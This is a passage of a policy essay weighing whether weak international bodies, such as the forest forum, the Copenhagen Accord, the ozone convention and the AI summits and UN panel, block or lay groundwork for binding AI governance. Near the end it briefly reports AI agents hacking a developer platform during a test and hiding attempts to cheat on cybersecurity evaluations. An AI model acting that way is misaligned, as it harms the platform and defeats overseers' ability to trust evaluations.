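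Dimitrov's own later remarks help this case. He told The Ecopolitics Podcast that the Cancún decisions were "actually very substantive" and that Paris is "not clearly an empty institution". The Cancún decisions were longer and more detailed than the Accord and had the conference's formal approval, but if they had substance, some of it came from Copenhagen.

Events after Cancún also count against the idea that adopting the Accord would have ended the talks. At Cancún, the conference adopted most of the Accord's main points, yet a year later, in Durban, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement with legal force by 2015. The Accord itself called for a review by 2015. Dimitrov could answer that the embarrassment of Copenhagen kept governments working. That may be true, but the summit was embarrassing because it failed to meet expectations, and the Accord would have disappointed many people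 even if the conference had adopted it.

The Paris Agreement is stronger than the Copenhagen Accord because it legally obliges each member to submit a pledge, and a more ambitious one every five years. Its targets are weaker than Kyoto's, which bound industrialised countries to specific numbers, and Dimitrov considers its compliance mechanism weaker too. A treaty with binding targets for the largest emitters was probably unavailable in 2009 whatever the leaders wrote in the Accord, because the US Senate had already made clear that it would not accept Kyoto's approach and China did not want to either. This weakens the argument that Copenhagen locked in voluntary pledges as the permanent format.

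Dimitrov's work with the EU delegation may have influenced his judgement, since the delegation had wanted a binding treaty and was not in the room when the five leaders made their deal. It also makes him a valuable witness to what the Europeans thought they had lost.

### Soft law against hard law

The forest and climate cases come from one author and one field. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, reached a related conclusion from disputes over trade, food and culture. They argue that one way states use soft law is to oppose binding rules they dislike. Legal scholars had mostly treated soft law as either a substitute for binding law or a step towards it.

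Shaffer and Pollack expect this when two conditions hold. States must disagree strongly about who gains and who loses from a rule, which gives them a motive, and several institutions must cover the same subject, which gives them an opportunity. If only one institution covers it, a state that likes the existing rule can usually block a rival text, since most international organisations decide by consensus, but if there are several, a state that dislikes the rule can take its case to the friendliest. Where powerful states broadly agree, Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to lead to binding law, much as its defenders hope.

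Their main example is the dispute over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require countries to base food safety restrictions on scientific risk assessment. The European Union wanted more room for precaution, so it pressed for language supporting this in the Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards. It hoped that WTO panels would then read the binding rules more leniently. It had mixed success.

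When states set a voluntary body against binding rules, Shaffer and Pollack argue, each type of law loses some of its advantages. The binding rules become less predictable because judges feel pressure to take the rival text into account. When delegates to the voluntary body expect someone to quote its texts in a trade dispute, they bargain over the wording as if they were writing a treaty, which makes the body more rigid. That rigidity matters for proposals to start with weak institutions, because their supporters value informal bodies as places where officials can discuss unfinished ideas.

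Soft law that states adopt to resist a stronger body can also become binding. Several governments feared that trade rules would prevent them from protecting their film and broadcasting industries. They obtained a non-binding UNESCO declaration on cultural diversity in 2001 and turned it into a binding convention in 2005. The convention provides only for voluntary conciliation of disputes, so it is still weaker than the WTO rules it was meant to counter. But the declaration led to a treaty in four years because the states behind it wanted one and had enough allies.

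Shaffer and Pollack do not quite cover the forest case. They distinguish four situations, all of which involve using new soft or hard law against existing soft or hard law, but opponents of a forest treaty were trying to prevent a law that nobody had written. This is harder to detect, because a state can try to prevent a new rule simply by praising the alternative, but usually has to engage publicly with an existing rule to weaken it.

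They also argue that a government may choose soft law simply because it is unsure of its interests and binding commitments would be hard to change later. Many governments are probably unsure of their interests in AI, and outsiders could not tell their preference for summits and panels from a wish to block something stronger. *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security*, a 2011 follow-up, applies the argument to security agreements, a category that would partly include an agreement on inspecting AI laboratories.

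### Whether there would have been a forest treaty anyway

In the short run, the forum probably did not prevent a treaty. The United States, Brazil and most developing countries opposed one in 2000, and even without the forum, any one of them could have stopped the talks from opening under a consensus rule. Governments had already failed to agree on a treaty in 1992 and 1997, before there was a permanent forum they could use as an excuse. Similarly, the partial test ban did not displace a full ban in 1963, because none was available.

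The forum could still have had a longer-term effect by giving governments a reason not to reopen the question before 2005. The size of that effect depends on how likely they were to reopen it otherwise. If the chance of treaty talks starting was 3 per cent a year, a five-year postponement removed at most a 14 per cent chance of talks. If it was 10 per cent a year, the postponement removed at most a 41 per cent chance. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, given who was opposed, and any talks could have failed to produce a treaty.

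The African governments had not ruled out a treaty, but they would support one only if it came with money. A permanent forum gave them something they had asked for and let everyone else finish the session without paying. If the treaty's supporters had been ready to offer a large fund, the forum might have lost them the African votes they needed. There is little sign that the supporters were ready to do so, and the United States and Brazil would still have had to agree.

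Dimitrov's argument also depends on his belief that if the talks had ended with nothing, campaigners would have noticed and kept pushing governments to negotiate. Experiments on voluntary programmes make it plausible that a weak measure relieves such pressure, but not all forest campaigners wanted a treaty. By 1997 many environmental groups opposed a forest convention because they feared it would make weak logging standards permanent. Others had put their effort into the Forest Stewardship Council, a private scheme founded in 1993 that certifies timber from well-managed forests. If the talks had openly failed, more campaigners might have turned to the Council instead of going back to the UN.

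One difficulty with this sceptical answer is that there is no period of open failure on forests to compare with, because governments set up something else after each disappointment: first the Forest Principles, then the panel, then the temporary forum, then the permanent one. If weak arrangements make refusal easier, the earlier ones may have contributed to the opposition in 2000. Brazil's remark about the Forest Principles is a possible sign of this, because Brazil answered a demand for a binding text by pointing to an existing non-binding one. But Brazil was a committed opponent whose position probably rested on control over the Amazon, and the public accounts of the session contain no similar remark from a wavering government.

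The records may not settle the question. Dimitrov concedes that intentions are hard to prove. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on informal meetings, which is where delegates argued over the forum's mandate. Outsiders have little evidence of which governments struck out the word "treaty" besides Dimitrov's article and the memories of the people he interviewed.

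### Signs of a decoy

What governments write and do is easier to observe than what they intend. Several signs would suggest that a weak body is a decoy, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Forum on Forests | Copenhagen Accord | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of binding rules propose the weak option | The United States did, but African ministers also wanted a forum | Its main authors included the United States and China, which did not want binding targets | A real compromise |
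| Drafters remove words that point to a treaty | "Negotiations", "legally binding" and "treaty" | The deadline for a binding treaty | Governments unsure of their interests |
| The text sets a date for review but requires no decision | "Consider" within five years | Review by 2015 | Nobody can promise a future consensus |
| Members use the mandate to stop proposals | Yes, according to Dimitrov | Does not apply, as the Accord created no forum | A wish to keep a small body to its task |
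| Wavering governments cite it when they refuse more | No clear public record | No clear public record, and talks resumed within a year | They may have had other reasons to refuse |

The first three signs are visible when governments set up a body, and they fit the Copenhagen Accord about as well as they fit the forest forum. Yet only the Accord's contents went into a binding agreement within six years. An observer in 2009 who relied on the founding text alone would have had trouble predicting this.

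The last two signs are more informative but take years to appear. Observers could record them more systematically by noting each time a delegate answers a proposal with "this is outside our mandate" or "another body is dealing with that", and whether the delegate's government had previously been open to the idea. They could also note which governments oppose even the weak option, as the United States did with the proposed AI panel, since these governments evidently do not feel they need a weak body to help them refuse a stronger one.

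The forest forum will offer a chance to test this. Its members are due to review the whole arrangement in 2030 and have begun to discuss what should follow. In May 2026 Malaysia, which had resisted a treaty at Rio, recommended an enhanced framework similar to those of the biodiversity and climate conventions, which are both treaties. If other governments reply that the forum already covers the subject, their replies will be on the record, and some may come from governments that had been undecided.

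## The case that weak bodies build the expertise and habits a stronger one needs

Supporters of a weak start can point to agreements on ozone and trade. In 1985 governments adopted an ozone convention that limited no chemicals, and two years later they adopted a protocol that required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting ones. A provisional trade agreement from 1947 grew into the World Trade Organization. According to the groundwork claim, the weak stage in such cases built expertise and habits that made the strong stage easier to reach. Not every weak body has led to a stronger agreement, however, and the UN Forum on Forests has met for a quarter of a century without producing a treaty.

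### What builds up

Most versions of the claim start with shared facts, because governments that disagree about the size of a danger cannot agree on how much to give up to reduce it. Suppose one government expects a technology to cause 2 units of damage and another expects 20. If a rule to prevent that damage would impose a burden of 10 units on each, only the second government will think it worthwhile. A joint study that moves both estimates to 15 would make the rule worthwhile to both, but the study could also move both estimates to 5 and end the talks.

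A treaty with inspections or penalties needs staff who can write technical rules and check what governments submit. Staff already trained by an earlier body save time, because otherwise recruitment starts only after governments have agreed on the treaty.

Routine reporting to a weak body makes it easier to comply with a stronger one later. A government that already reports each year on its largest AI training runs, for example, has decided which ministry collects the figures and worked through confidentiality with its companies, so a legal duty to report adds little work. The earlier reports also provide the baseline needed for a commitment such as a 30 per cent cut.

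Officials who meet regularly learn which of their counterparts can deliver what they promise and which objections are bluffs. This knowledge makes a binding deal less risky, though much of it is lost when diplomats change posts every few years. Definitions are also easier to agree on early, before anyone knows which wording will cost them money.

An existing forum helps most after an accident, because governments don't have to spend months deciding whom to invite, who will chair and who will pay. If Manulak is right that reform requires many governments to prepare at the same time, a regular meeting also gives them a date to prepare for.

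Most of these things also make an existing body hard to leave. The two sides therefore largely agree about what builds up, but they dispute whether a stronger body can use it.

In the earlier example, the states kept their panel because replacing it with an inspectorate, at a founding cost of 20 units, would have left them 4 units worse off over ten years. They would switch if the inspectorate could take over enough of the panel's staff, data and definitions to bring its founding cost below 16 units.

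### Soft law as a way station

The usual academic version of this idea comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. In a 2000 article, which Shaffer and Pollack quote, they wrote that states sometimes design soft law "as a way station to harder legalization", but that it is often preferable on its own terms. They did not claim that soft law generally becomes harder law.

Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, explain why states might need an intermediate step before a stronger agreement. Governments are often unsure about the problem, about what other governments can and will do, and about reactions at home. A limited commitment lets them find out before they promise more. The paper describes three routes, which states can combine: they can start with a framework convention and make its rules more precise, start with a few members and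 admit others, or start with a non-binding text and later make it binding.

A weak body can make a government more likely to sign a binding AI treaty by revealing whether it would gain from one. Suppose a government thinks a treaty is equally likely to gain it 10 units or lose it 12. It would lose 1 unit on average, so it refuses. Now suppose it can first join a weak body, at a loss of 1 unit, and learn which outcome the treaty would bring. It would then sign only if it stood to gain. Joining is worthwhile because its average gain is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units. The chance that it signs the treaty also rises from zero to 50 per cent.

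Now suppose the government is more hopeful and puts the chance of a gain at 70 per cent. If it were offered only the treaty, it would sign at once, for an average gain of 3.4. Waiting for the weak body's findings is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so it prefers to wait, and the chance that it signs falls from 100 to 70 per cent. Waiting would still be worth 3.9 if the delay reduced the possible gain from 10 to 7. So although a weak body can bring in doubtful governments, it can also make willing ones less likely to sign.

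Learning also doesn't persuade a government that already knows it would lose. The claim holds for such governments only if taking part changes what they want. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls scholars who believe this happens "transformationalists". They recommend admitting nearly every state, starting with soft obligations, deciding by near-unanimity and avoiding coercion. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI fits this description fairly well.

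Downs doubts that such deliberation is the usual reason governments change their minds. Research mostly attributes these shifts to changes in prices and technology. Mass media and campaign groups also soon bring new information to governments outside a regime, as well as to those inside it.

### Two proposals for AI

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, develop the case for a soft start in most detail. They compare formal and informal arrangements on six points:

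- whether states need binding commitments or flexibility
- how much authority states will hand over
- how closely states guard information
- whether the cost of reaching an agreement matters more than the cost of running it
- how much administration the work requires
- whether the work is routine or uncertain

Much of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's analysis favours a strong body in the long run. They argue that violations will be hard to detect, that governments will be tempted to cheat because AI shifts the balance of power, and that one country's AI policy affects others. They find it hard to avoid concluding that an organisation with binding legislative, dispute settlement and enforcement powers would suit the task better.

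But they don't think governments will agree to one yet. AI touches national security, its problems are hard to foresee, and powerful states want different rules. Agreeing on a treaty would therefore take a lot of time and bargaining, and agreeing on guidelines would take much less. So they want an organisation that starts informally in a neutral country, with a small administration and non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Binding instruments, oversight and enforcement could follow once governments know more and agree on more.

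Path dependence is also why they are in a hurry. They want to involve governments before each develops its own AI policy, because diverging national policies "may be hard to rescind without political damage". By 2020 they no longer insisted on a new organisation. One candidate they considered was the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an informal forum inside a formal organisation, but it would need a way to represent countries outside the OECD.

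The proposal does not explain how the soft stage would become the hard one. Erdélyi and Goldsmith write that full formality "might become the best option one day", but they name no date, event or vote that would start the change. They also report that enthusiasm was already falling in some AI forums because the work had produced so little, so goodwill can decline as well as grow.

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) also favours building on what exists, but not as a step towards a central body. It describes the present AI institutions as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies that mostly work separately. To strengthen this complex, the paper proposes that the bodies divide up tasks, share information and align around common goals that an expert body develops. For now the OECD could supply some of the expertise through indicators and country rankings,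 perhaps at the request of the G20, which has already handed it parts of international tax policy.

Roberts and colleagues base part of their case on the familiar worry that central mandates are brittle. They add that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material and is used in many sectors, so a central agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. The point about bottlenecks is debatable, because the most capable models depend on advanced chips that very few companies can make, and Roberts and colleagues themselves note that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated.

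They also warn that the institutions usually cited as models for an AI body took a long time to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 but gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on decades of cooperation among experts. These examples support the idea that groundwork matters, but the climate panel's groundwork was laid before the institution existed, and much of it came from scientific programmes rather than a forum of governments.

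Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the weak complex has achieved little. Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and companies can choose among competing standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues prefer strengthening these institutions mainly because they think rivalry between states rules out the alternatives, so their argument would weaken if the rivalry eased.

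### Ozone: a convention, a hole and DuPont

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a committee in 1977 to coordinate research, and a group of legal and technical experts later began drafting a convention. Governments adopted it in Vienna in March 1985. It committed them to research, monitoring and information sharing, but not to any limit on CFCs.

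Governments had been trying to write the Vienna Convention and a protocol at the same time, which weakens the case that the convention led directly to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) records that in May 1984 the experts were told to finish the convention and continue work on a possible protocol. Governments could already agree on the convention, but *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a college anthology, describes a deadlock over the protocol between a proposal to ban CFCs in aerosols worldwide and the European Community's recommendation of a cut of only 30 per cent.

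The Vienna Convention still helped over the next two years. The Vienna conference called for workshops on how to control CFCs fairly and for further protocol talks, with 1987 as the target date, whereas the founders of the forest forum promised only to consider a recommendation. UNEP had also planned an expert evaluation of the ozone layer for early 1986, partly for use in the convention process. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that the negotiators who met in Geneva in December 1986 therefore had fresh science, tested policy options and a treaty they could attach a protocol to.

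But much of the pressure came from outside the convention. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention. The convention's official handbook, United Nations (2018), simplifies this history by placing discoveries over the Antarctic before both treaties.

Industry also changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international rules offered DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, new and more profitable markets when CFC profits were falling and the United States was threatening to regulate CFCs anyway. The legal scholar Sunstein (2011) gives much of the credit to aggressive American diplomacy and to American companies' work on substitutes. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other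 country had complied.

Given these conditions, governments would probably have agreed on limits without the convention, though perhaps a year or two later. Even that delay would have mattered, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. But a weak AI body could not expect a treaty to follow within two years, as it did here, unless a leading country and its largest companies also came to want one.

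### Acid rain: measuring who pollutes whom

The weak stage deserves more credit in the case of acid rain. Scandinavian governments blamed their acidified lakes on pollution from abroad, especially from Britain and West Germany, which were reluctant to accept responsibility. Countries on both sides of the Cold War joined the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, which called for them to reduce pollution as far as possible but set no numerical targets.

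The convention's most useful part was a monitoring programme called EMEP, which had started shortly before it. Scientists combined readings from stations across Europe with emissions and weather data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others. Governments could still argue about what to do, but they could much less easily deny that the pollution crossed borders.

Members agreed in 1984 to share EMEP's costs, and a year later many of them accepted the first binding cut in sulphur. A freeze on nitrogen oxides followed in 1988. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, negotiators used a computer model from an East–West research institute near Vienna to compare the costs of different ways to protect soils and lakes. The protocol's binding limits drew directly on measurements and methods from the weak stage, and negotiators could hardly have set different limits for each country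 without those years of shared data.

Outside events also mattered. The convention came about partly because both sides in the Cold War wanted something harmless to cooperate on. West Germany had resisted strict controls but began to demand them in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Britain refused to sign the 1985 protocol, yet its emissions also fell by more than 30 per cent by 1993 as heavy industry shrank and power stations burned less coal. Some of the signatories' cuts would presumably have happened without a protocol too.

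### Trade: the agreement that was supposed to be temporary

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a weak first step that nobody intended. In 1947, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts and agreed to apply them provisionally while they finished the charter of a full International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved the charter. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking and would instead seek legislation to make American participation in the GATT more effective.

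That is close to what the refusal claim predicts, since having the GATT made it easier to give up the more ambitious charter. But the charter was already failing in Washington, so the GATT probably saved part of the project. Protectionists thought the charter went too far, and some supporters of free trade thought it had too many exceptions.

The GATT's tariff commitments were binding and precise, but its institutions were weak. Its secretariat formally belonged to the interim commission for the International Trade Organization, which was never established. A government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and Downs links this to several violations, including American limits on sugar imports and Japanese limits on beef and citrus.

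GATT members nevertheless learned how to judge disputes. At first, groups of delegates discussed complaints, but from the early 1950s small panels heard them. Over four decades, these panels developed procedures and wrote a large collection of reports. When the WTO opened in 1995, it inherited more from its predecessor than the successor in any other case. It took over the GATT's secretariat, and its members agreed that it would be guided by the GATT's decisions and customary practices.

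The process took 47 years from the GATT's first application in 1948. A 1955 attempt to create a small organisation to run the GATT also failed in Congress. By the time of the talks that created the WTO, the United States and Europe wanted new rules on services and intellectual property. Other governments wanted to restrain the United States, which had begun to punish trade practices it considered unfair without waiting for the GATT. According to Downs, the negotiating history gives every indication that there would have been no agreement without stronger enforcement.

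The United States and the European Community could also bypass the holdouts. They planned to leave the old agreement for the new one, so a country that refused the whole package would lose its guaranteed access to both markets. An AI panel that publishes its reports for everyone gives its strongest members no similar benefit to withhold.

The stronger institution could also be weakened. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing.

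### Starting without a treaty

All three of these cases began with a treaty. The AI summits, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue did not, so they would have to follow Abbott and Snidal's route from a non-binding text to a binding one, which may be less common. In a set of case studies, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) found few soft-law agreements that stood on their own. States mostly used soft law to supplement binding law or fill gaps in it.

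Some voluntary texts have become binding. In January 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on what countries should report after a nuclear accident that might affect their neighbours. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification that drew on the guidelines. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary scheme under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals would respect an importing country's refusal to accept them. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made the procedure binding and started from the scheme's existing list of chemicals.

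In both cases the voluntary text described in some detail what the treaty later required, so governments could reuse it quickly or had already practised it. Most AI declarations are much more general. A voluntary procedure for reporting serious AI accidents would resemble those texts more closely, though governments might still not make it binding until an accident happened.

### The weak bodies that did not grow

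The ozone, acid rain and trade cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often weak bodies grow stronger. The forest forum stayed weak, and in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset only about one in fourteen informal bodies acquired both a treaty and a secretariat.

Downs and colleagues ran a fairer test on fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Fourteen had begun in the way transformationalists recommend, with wide membership, soft duties and no coercion. Seven had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and then expanded. Downs and colleagues scored each agreement by how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed it.

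| | Soft, inclusive start | Small start with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 14 | 7 |
| Typical (median) change in behaviour | Lower | 53 per cent higher |
| Later development | Nearly a third apparently achieved nothing | Membership grew by 308 per cent on average |

The gap in behaviour remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the agreements. Across all fifty agreements, those that had changed behaviour more also tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs concludes that adding members to a strong agreement may be easier than strengthening a weak one. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a formal model to describe a related trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last long and broad, shallow ones that end sooner.

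These results are weak evidence against the groundwork claim. The scores are crude, as Downs acknowledges, and 21 agreements is a very small sample. The scores also count every change since each agreement was signed, including changes that would have happened anyway. States may choose strong enforcement where they already expect to succeed. And more than two-thirds of the soft agreements achieved something, so a soft start is not usually a complete waste, at least among agreements that were still in force.

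Downs also accepts that starting with a small group of countries doesn't help if it leaves out the ones that matter. For AI, those would be the United States and China, and the need to include them is the best reason to accept a softer agreement.

Weak bodies may also take too long to lead to binding agreements. A body founded in 2025 would have a binding successor in 2027 at the pace of the ozone talks, in 2031 at the pace of the first sulphur cuts, in 2036 at the pace of nuclear safeguards (eleven years from the founding of the IAEA to the Non-Proliferation Treaty), and in 2072 at the pace of the GATT. Companies now release more capable AI models every few months, so even a weak body that led to a treaty could do so after the most important decisions had been made.

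### From meeting to inspecting

None of the three main cases produced an inspectorate like the one people propose for AI. Members of the ozone and air pollution treaties mostly report their own figures, and the WTO judges complaints that governments bring to it. Experience in running meetings well may teach an organisation little about inspecting a site whose owner wants to conceal something.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It has banned these weapons since 1975, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the treaty has no formal process for inspection or verification. Its members have met regularly since 1980. In the 1990s their experts studied possible ways to verify the ban, and negotiators wrote a long draft protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information.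 The members had a meeting place, shared vocabulary, technical studies and a draft text, but still got no inspectors. While the ban was in force, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

Governments can also set up an inspectorate quickly when they want one. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out a new treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. The agency trained inspectors, sent them to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. Inspections began less than seven months after the two leaders signed the treaty. However, the two governments had held arms control talks for decades, and counting missiles is much easier than judging what an AI model can do. Wasil and colleagues note that states modelled the chemical weapons inspectorate on the IAEA, an existing inspectorate in another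 field.

Experience in measurement seems to transfer better than experience in convening. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists with no authority over any government. They spent two decades working out how to exchange and compare earthquake records, and ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The end of the Cold War did more than seismology to make the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 possible, but the group's work gave governments a tested system on which to build the treaty's monitoring network.

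AI has a similar gap, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check much of what a strong treaty might restrict. Wasil and colleagues list verification methods among the main subjects for further research. A weak body could help by running trials, for example by comparing a company's declarations about a training run with its data centre's electricity use. Participating states would only have to let outsiders test the method at a few sites, without accepting any limits on their AI programmes. Under its present mandate, the UN's AI panel could write about such trials but not run them.

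## What the record of international AI bodies since 2018 shows

The AI bodies are too young to show how long weak institutions last, but eight years of proposals, summits and votes offer some evidence on the four claims. It helps to know whether each body's members could change it, whether officials cited it when someone proposed something stronger, and whether anyone later used its expertise.

### A study panel that became part of the OECD

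In 2018, Canada and France proposed a panel to study AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States was the only G7 member to oppose it. White House officials reportedly objected that the panel could hold back AI companies and would duplicate work already under way at the OECD, which issued AI principles in 2019.

The second objection resembles the refusal claim, since officials cited one weak body as a reason to reject another. The objection did not last long. Canada and France turned the project into the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), put its secretariat inside the OECD and gave its experts practical projects on topics like data governance and the future of work. The United States joined in time for the launch in June 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented joining as a way for democracies to counter China's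 use of AI. Rivalry with China may have mattered more to Washington than the redesign, though the link to the OECD probably made joining easier.

GPAI grew from 15 members to 29, and in July 2024 governments merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The combined partnership kept the name and had 44 members, including every OECD country. This is nearly the opposite of entrenchment, because governments redesigned the body before it opened and ended its separate existence four years later. But none of the changes gave it authority over states. That fits Abbott and Faude's suggestion that bodies that are easy to create lead to more bodies of the same kind.

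The OECD's influence on later rules is easier to trace than GPAI's. Its principles are not binding, but they define an "AI system", and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use the 2023 version of that definition with small changes. The groundwork claim predicts this kind of reuse. But a shared definition is a modest contribution, and the AI Act took much of its structure from existing EU product safety laws.

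### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government called the first summit the AI Safety Summit, but none of the three later hosts kept "safety" in the title. The table below takes its figures for Paris and New Delhi from *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article by Nawar, an economist at Cairo University.

| Summit | Main subject | Who endorsed the main text | Other results |
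|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from the most capable models | 28 countries, including the United States and China | An expert report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, inclusion and sustainability | 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | An EU plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI |
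| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | 86 countries, including the United States and China | More than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges |

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) gives 89 endorsements for New Delhi, but this figure includes international organisations as well as countries.

The summits have no founding text, and so no mandate that could be frozen, and each host writes a new agenda, but this freedom has not made them stronger. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which Chatham House published as the New Delhi meeting opened, describes how safety and security, which once defined the agenda, now compete with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the conference and its trade fair. Chatham House thought the main programme was too crowded to produce any real agreement on governance,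 and saw more promise in small expert and regional meetings.

This looks like crowding out within a single body, as new subjects and participants left less room for the original subject. It does not show that the summits took attention from a treaty, because ministers might never have met to discuss AI safety without them. The summits also have not made the subject seem settled, since the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, nearly three years after Bletchley Park.

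The summit series looks likely to continue in much the same form. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) reports that governments have announced hosts through 2028, but that the series still depends on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Velasco and colleagues think this limits its long-term effect on policy. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the expert report that came out of Bletchley Park, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the result. The series resembles the informal bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, most of which lasted without acquiring a treaty or a secretariat.

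The best evidence that the summits laid groundwork comes from Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for similar documents. Lawmakers were therefore demanding something many companies had already agreed to do. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such frameworks in 2023, so Seoul mostly spread an existing practice. The binding versions also came from a state legislature and the EU, while no international body has taken up the promises.

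Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, so some of the summits' expertise has passed to another international body, though that body is also weak. Governments have done less to connect the summits with the UN process. DFRLab found that the New Delhi declaration mentions neither the UN panel nor the Global Dialogue and contains no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards.

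There is no clear public case of an official refusing a treaty because the summits already covered the subject. This is only mildly reassuring, because no government has proposed a general AI treaty with inspections.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has considered a stronger institution. In June 2023 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. He then appointed an advisory body, which published its final report in September 2024. It discussed an institution with powers of verification and enforcement, but left this as an option for later if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year.

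This is the closest the UN has come to choosing between a weak start and a strong institution. The advisers cited the state of the risks as their reason for delay. They did not claim that existing forums made an agency unnecessary, so the episode gives the refusal claim little support. Governments then accepted less than the advisers had proposed. They promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement. The General Assembly created them in August 2025, with a dialogue that meets once a year.

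Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the talks in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His side wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating the panel's experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, although four of its forty experts work mainly for American ones.

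They also wanted to protect it from the rest of the UN. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations by fighting over mandates and lobbying governments for positions that would strengthen their own. This is first-hand evidence that an organisation's staff gain from keeping it going, which is the first premise of the entrenchment claim. Governments responded by restricting the UN to administrative support and drawing that support from a group of agencies instead of the UN's digital technology office. The panel therefore started without the kind of large permanent staff that protected organisations in Debre and Dijkstra's study.

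The AI panel's founding resolution is vague about procedure. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member governments that decides the rules for conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. Governments could not agree on an equivalent for the AI panel and, in Oweke's words, adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". This vagueness could help the panel adapt, because its members can develop new practices without a formal amendment. But the resolution clearly limits the panel to civilian AI, so negotiators working on autonomous weapons cannot use the panel as their scientific adviser.

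The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but it had to vote on appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel cannot dictate AI governance, since its reports may not prescribe policies.

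The panel has worked quickly so far. It presented its first report in July 2026 and published a brief in September on a security breach at Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that AI agents hacked the platform between May and July during a test OpenAI had started. The panel found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that agents hid attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. Bengio said the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

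Here a weak body gave governments a shared account of a serious incident about two months after it ended, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. But Oweke notes that the faster briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The AI panel also has no right to demand company records, so it relies on what companies and outside researchers disclose. It is too early to tell whether any government will use the brief to write rules.

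The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) reports more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations. By either count, most of the world's governments attended. Finland's delegation called the Dialogue an "inclusive forum".

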